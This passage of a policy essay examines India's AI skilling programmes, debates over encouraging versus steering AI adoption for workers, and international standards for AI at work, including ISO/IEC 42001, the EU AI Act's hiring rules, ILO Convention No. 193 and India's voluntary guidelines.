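Programmes for AI and digital skills mostly publish how many people start. FutureSkills Prime, which the technology ministry runs with Nasscom, had more than 1.85 million sign-ups by August 2025, and about 337,000 people had completed a course. That 18 per cent completion rate is not unusual for online learning, where many people sign up just to look around. The headline figures don't include how many people found a job or got a promotion as a result. In November 2025 the government added YUVA AI for All, a free course of about four and a half hours that it hopes 10 million people will take. The course may be worth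 taking as an introduction to AI, but it is too short to retrain a displaced worker, such as a claims processor, for a new occupation.

NITI Aayog says India's efforts are "spread thin across numerous ministries and agencies" and proposes an India AI Talent Mission to bring them together. The mission would teach AI throughout the education system, attract AI specialists to India and retrain existing workers on a large scale. Better coordination would at least make it possible to track trainees from enrolment to employment.

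The choice of skills is more doubtful. NITI Aayog's 2025 roadmap lists prompt engineers first among the new roles companies are creating. Writing instructions for AI has since become part of ordinary office work, and models have become much better at understanding vague ones, so someone who spent 2025 training as a prompt engineer probably chose badly. Trainees who aimed at AI-intensive work also had lower returns in the study by Hyman and colleagues. India would do better to pay training companies partly for results, such as whether a trainee is employed at higher pay a year later, and let them work out with employers what to teach.

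Two randomised trials in India give some grounds for hope. *Learning and Earning* (2017), by Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani, found that women in poor parts of Delhi who were eligible for a six-month tailoring course were about six percentage points more likely to have a job 18 months later. *Can Information about Jobs Improve the Effectiveness of Vocational Training?* (2024), by Bhaskar Chakravorty and colleagues, tested a cheaper measure in Bihar and Jharkhand, where young people in a rural skills scheme often left the jobs it found for them. It reports that two sessions on what those jobs were like made trainees about 17 per cent more likely to stay in them. Neither trial involved office workers, but both show that Indian researchers can test a training scheme properly. When a course has more applicants than places, assigning the places by lottery would allow such a test at almost no extra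 cost. These tests would be a good use of the research money in the white paper's second recommendation.

### Whether to encourage AI or steer it

The recommendation to keep encouraging AI has serious critics. Acemoglu, whose work on displacement and new tasks underlies much of the white paper's approach, wants governments to change the kind of AI that companies develop. His paper *The Humanist Review of AI*, summarised in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), describes a trap in which technology companies build automation tools because they expect businesses to want them, and businesses plan for automation because they expect no other tools to be available. Tools that make workers more capable might also be profitable, but neither group has much reason to be the first to change its plans.

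Acemoglu proposes breaking the trap by creating demand among companies for pro-worker tools, funding demonstrations that the tools work, opening the market to new firms and paying for the infrastructure they need. He admits no single policy would be enough.

Most of this is aimed at countries that are home to the big AI developers. India mainly buys its most advanced AI from abroad, so it has more influence over what it buys than over what developers build. That influence can still be considerable. India has about a million community health workers, known as ASHAs, who visit families in villages. An AI tool that helped them recognise a dangerous pregnancy would replace hardly anyone, because most of those villages never had a doctor. A government order for a million users would interest any developer.

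Two researchers at O. P. Jindal Global University distinguished between adopting and adapting AI in an essay for Deccan Herald, shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026. Adoption means fitting existing AI tools into existing work, while adaptation means shaping the technology to suit what a country has. Rich countries with high wages and too few workers have good reason to develop technology that saves labour, but India has millions of new jobseekers every year and a shortage of stable jobs. They warn that if India copies the same technology, displaced workers will tend to move sideways or down into crowded occupations, which may lead to stagnant pay more than unemployment.

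The white paper recommends using AI on "hard" tasks, which involve ambiguity, other people or unpredictable physical surroundings, and being wary of automating the "easy", codifiable tasks that employ so many graduates. The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is already becoming outdated because AI agents now cope with a good deal of ambiguity, especially in software. Physical work is the only part of the "hard" category that still looks clearly out of reach for most of them.

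It is also difficult to tell in advance which tools will help workers and which will harm them. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied looks pro-worker, but it let agents resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, so a company with a fixed number of issues could use it to manage with 13 per cent fewer agents. Kumar and Narayanan's earlier proposal to subsidise augmenting tools has this problem, since the state would be paying for software without knowing how employers would use it. Tying the subsidy to headcount or pay would be safer, though companies would then claim it for staff they would have kept anyway.

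The best reply to the critics is that Indian companies could lose export contracts if they refuse to adopt AI. A foreign client doesn't care how many graduates India has to employ. Suppose AI cuts the labour a contract needs by a fifth and wages are 60 per cent of its cost. A rival in Manila or Kraków that adopts AI can then charge 12 per cent less. An Indian company with 1,000 people on such contracts would keep 800 of them if it adopted AI and lost no work. If it refused, and a third of its clients left when their contracts came up for renewal, it would keep 667. Refusing would save more jobs than adopting AI only if the company lost less than a fifth of its business.

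NITI Aayog similarly warns that failing to act in time could mean irreversible job losses in technology services and weaker competitiveness. This is a prediction made with the industry's help rather than a record of clients who left, and the action its roadmap calls for involves training people at least as much as buying software. The 800 jobs in the example aren't guaranteed either, because a client could decide that with AI it no longer needs an outsourcing company. Still, India can't hold back a technology that its competitors are free to use, so the researchers' advice is probably right for exporters.

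The argument from foreign competition is much weaker for work that Indians do for other Indians. A state-owned bank's Hindi helpline, for example, won't lose its callers to a call centre in Manila. ICRIER's *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market* also puts the spread of AI first, but it calls for coordinated investment in skills, infrastructure and institutions alongside it, and says AI could bring huge productivity gains in public and social services. The government is often the customer or owner of such services, so it can set conditions. Before the bank automates its helpline, the finance ministry could require a plan that covers the agents' pay while they retrain and names the vacancies they are training for.

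## Global standards for AI at work

When Kamakoti announced the white paper, he told ANI that the rules for using AI should be the same worldwide. Jagran reports the remark in one sentence, without his reasons or an example of such a rule. Jagran also says the planned white paper would cover global standards, but the three press accounts of the paper CeRAI later published don't mention such standards.

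He could have meant identical rules everywhere, or a shared minimum that each country may add to. The difference is large for employers. Most governments could probably accept that a company should tell applicants when software ranks them, but few would agree to the same minimum wage for delivery riders in Chennai and Copenhagen.

India's government has been cautious about binding rules on AI. In June 2026 it abstained in the vote on the first global labour treaty to cover automated decisions. Its own AI guidelines, which CeRAI's head helped write, are voluntary.

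### What each kind of standard can require

| Kind | Who writes it | What it can require of an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Experts from national standards bodies | Nothing by itself, though a client or a law can make it compulsory |
| Binding law | A legislature | Specific duties, with fines for breaking them |
| International labour convention | Governments, employers and unions at the ILO | Nothing until a country ratifies it and applies it at home |
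| Voluntary principles | A government or an international body | Nothing enforceable |

In practice, voluntary standards and binding rules overlap. A European company can write a voluntary standard into its contract with an Indian supplier, which must then follow the standard or lose the business. EU law also relies on technical standards. A company that follows a European standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. Delays in writing those standards were one reason the EU postponed some of its rules for AI.

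### A certificate for managing AI

ISO and IEC, two international organisations for technical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or buys. An employer that adopts the standard must assess the risks of its AI, consider the consequences for individuals and groups, assign responsibility, monitor the systems and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the employer must justify leaving any out. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation. Infosys obtained a certificate in 2024.

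The standard doesn't set thresholds for an AI system's results. Suppose a company's hiring software shortlists 12 per cent of men and 6 per cent of equally qualified women. A certified company should have a process for noticing the gap and a person who decides what to do about it, but the standard doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. The certificate may help a client choose between suppliers, but it does little for a woman the software has rejected and gives her no right to an explanation.

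ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest thing to the uniform rule Kamakoti wants, since its text is the same in every country. Countries could agree on it partly because it leaves the most contentious decisions to each organisation.

### The EU's rules on hiring and managing workers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk list includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes software that helps decide promotions and dismissals, allocates tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits, or monitors performance.

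The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, inform staff and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants that AI is helping to decide their case. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Fines for breaking these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

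None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt from most of the duties unless their design changes significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to launch a hiring tool just before the start date and then avoid significant design changes, even if the tool needs correcting.

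Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only postponed them. The amendment does simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes. But a small company that makes hiring software will still have to meet the main requirements eventually.

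Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a call centre that uses cameras and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban does not cover software that detects a customer's anger.

### The treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first international labour standard specifically for platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country's government, employer and worker delegates vote separately at the ILO. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws* reports that India's employer and worker delegates voted for the treaty while its government abstained.

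The treaty covers employees and self-employed people who work through a digital platform that uses automated decisions to organise or facilitate their work. It doesn't mention AI by name, but ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that the treaty's rules on automated systems cover systems that use AI.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if an automated decision withholds their pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Governments must make sure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement"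 in both the explanations and the reviews.

These rights address the two main complaints Kumar and Narayanan heard from Indian gig workers: unclear pay and having no human to contact. A separate article requires clear information on pay and deductions. The treaty would do less for the rider who misses a bonus because her twentieth order never arrives. Not assigning her one order may not count as a "significant" decision, although moving her to a lower tier probably would.

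The convention also leaves unclear how much a human has to do in a review. De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side during the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision. A platform could read "appropriate" more narrowly. Employers and unions settled this article in private, so courts will find less in the record about what the negotiators meant than for most of the treaty.

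The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind any country before June 2027, and it will bind India only if India ratifies it. India's government argued during the negotiations that countries needed room to regulate in ways that suit their labour markets, and that early commitments could constrain a fast-changing industry. Shashi Tharoor, an opposition member of parliament, called India's abstention a "national disgrace" and wanted the standards written into Indian law, according to Webindia123's *"National disgrace"* (2026).

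### India's guidelines and state laws

India's technology ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, chaired the committee that drafted them. The guidelines set out seven principles, including "people first", fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint". They recommend a national database of AI incidents, channels for complaints and new bodies to coordinate policy. The committee concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law for the time being, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks.

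An Indian employer can use the guidelines to draw up an internal policy, such as requiring a person to approve every dismissal that AI recommends. An employer that ignores them breaks no law, but they could become binding on contractors if a ministry made them a condition of public contracts.

States have gone further for gig workers, of whom India had about 12 million in the 2025 financial year. Karnataka, Telangana, Bihar and Jharkhand require platforms to disclose, to varying degrees, how automated systems monitor workers or influence decisions about them. Policy Circle says India need not ratify the ILO treaty immediately, but doubts that different state laws can work indefinitely for platforms that operate across state borders. It argues for common principles within India, and its reasoning is much like the argument for global ones.

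A newer national proposal may be coming. In October 2026, Mathrubhumi linked technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw with a consultation paper on AI, though the paper may concern deepfakes more than employment.

### An Indian company that screens for a European client

Suppose a BPO company in Chennai screens 10,000 applications for an insurer hiring in Munich. Its AI ranks the applicants and rejects 9,000. Recruiters in Chennai read the other 1,000 applications and send the insurer 300 names.

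The AI Act reaches companies outside Europe if people use their AI's output in the EU. According to its preamble, this is meant to stop European companies from avoiding the rules by sending work abroad. From December 2027, the Chennai company would therefore have a deployer's duties if it bought the screening software, and a provider's as well if it built the software. The Act's ban on inferring emotions already prevents the company from scoring applicants' enthusiasm in video interviews.

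A German regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. It could easily collect one from the insurer, so the insurer is likely to write the legal duties into the contract and demand compensation if the BPO company breaks them. The insurer may also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The manager in Chennai would then treat the law and the voluntary standard much the same, because she would have to meet both to keep a contract her company depends on.

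European data protection law already applies, and restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. The Chennai company therefore couldn't safely describe its ranking as mere advice if the insurer never considers anyone ranked below the cut-off.

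The other instruments would do little for the applicants. The ILO treaty doesn't cover people who apply for an ordinary job, and De Stefano notes that the negotiating record supports leaving out simple job boards. India's guidelines are voluntary. India's 2023 data protection law exempts Indian companies from most of its duties when they process the data of people abroad under a contract with a foreign client, though they must still keep the data secure. The exemption spares outsourcing companies a second set of rules, but it leaves European applicants dependent on European law.

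If the company used the same software to screen applicants for clerk jobs at an Indian bank in Pune, a rejected applicant would have no general right to learn that AI ranked her or why, although Indian law forbids employers to discriminate by sex when they recruit. An applicant in Munich who received the same score from the same system could demand an explanation.

### Whether the rules should be the same everywhere

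That contrast is probably the best argument for Kamakoti's position. A clerk in Pune needs an explanation as much as one in Munich does, and arguably more if she has no savings to live on while she looks for other work.

A second, commercial argument is that if only India regulated AI screening, clients could move the work to a country that didn't. If the Chennai company charges 50 rupees per application, including 5 for record-keeping, audits and oversight, a rival without those costs could charge 45. Governments that fear losing business to such rivals may all keep their rules weak, even if each would prefer stronger ones.

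For European clients, the AI Act already removes much of the advantage of looser local rules, because a rival in Manila would have to follow the same rules as a company in Chennai. Rules that cover output used in the client's country can therefore prevent undercutting without a world treaty, but only if the client's country has such rules.

Strict rules could even bring work to India. Having a person spend two minutes on each of the insurer's 9,000 rejected applications would take 300 hours. That would cost 60,000 rupees in Chennai, at 200 rupees an hour, and 900,000 rupees in Munich, at 30 euros an hour and 100 rupees to the euro. But two minutes may only be enough time to approve the AI's decision, and the reviewer could take the blame for its mistakes.

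One argument against uniform rules is that labour markets differ. Hindustan Times' *Why India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia will write different AI-at-work playbooks* (2026) is an opinion article whose writer is often asked by regional managers for one AI template to use from Bengaluru to Riyadh to Manila. It is more about company plans than law, but the same objection applies to global rules. A Gulf state that relies on foreign workers can see automation as a way to need fewer of them, while India has millions of new jobseekers to employ. A global rule that promoted or discouraged automation would suit one of them badly. A rule that employers must explain why they reject an applicant depends much less on how many jobseekers a country has.

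Compliance costs are a more practical problem. If the 5 rupees per application comes from a fixed cost of 5 million rupees a year spread over a million applications, a small recruitment agency with 20,000 applications would pay 250 rupees for each, five times what it could charge. It would have to leave the market or buy the service from a larger company. The EU decided to delay its own rules and ease them for smaller firms, which suggests that the burden is real even in rich countries. It would be heavier for most Indian agencies, although a duty to answer rejected applicants' questions costs far less than a requirement to produce a full set of technical documents.

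The objection that richer countries write the rules applies more to the AI Act than to the ILO treaty. India had no vote on the AI Act, yet its exporters will have to follow it. At the ILO, every country has the same number of votes, and India's employers and unions supported the treaty. Rich countries were also divided on it. According to the National Law Review, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain abstained along with India. India's government can reasonably say that the treaty came too early, but it would be hard to argue that the West imposed it.

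A short list of shared minimum rights looks more realistic than uniform rules for everything. The AI Act and the ILO treaty were written for different workers, but both include notice that an automated system is in use, an explanation of a harmful decision and some human oversight. Countries could agree on those rights and still decide for themselves about pay, employment status and who funds retraining.

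India could begin without a treaty. From December 2027, its outsourcing companies will need procedures for telling European applicants about the use of AI and helping clients explain its decisions. Parliament could require large employers to give applicants in India the same information and explanations. Many of the procedures would already exist, so most of the extra cost would be the time staff spend answering applicants.
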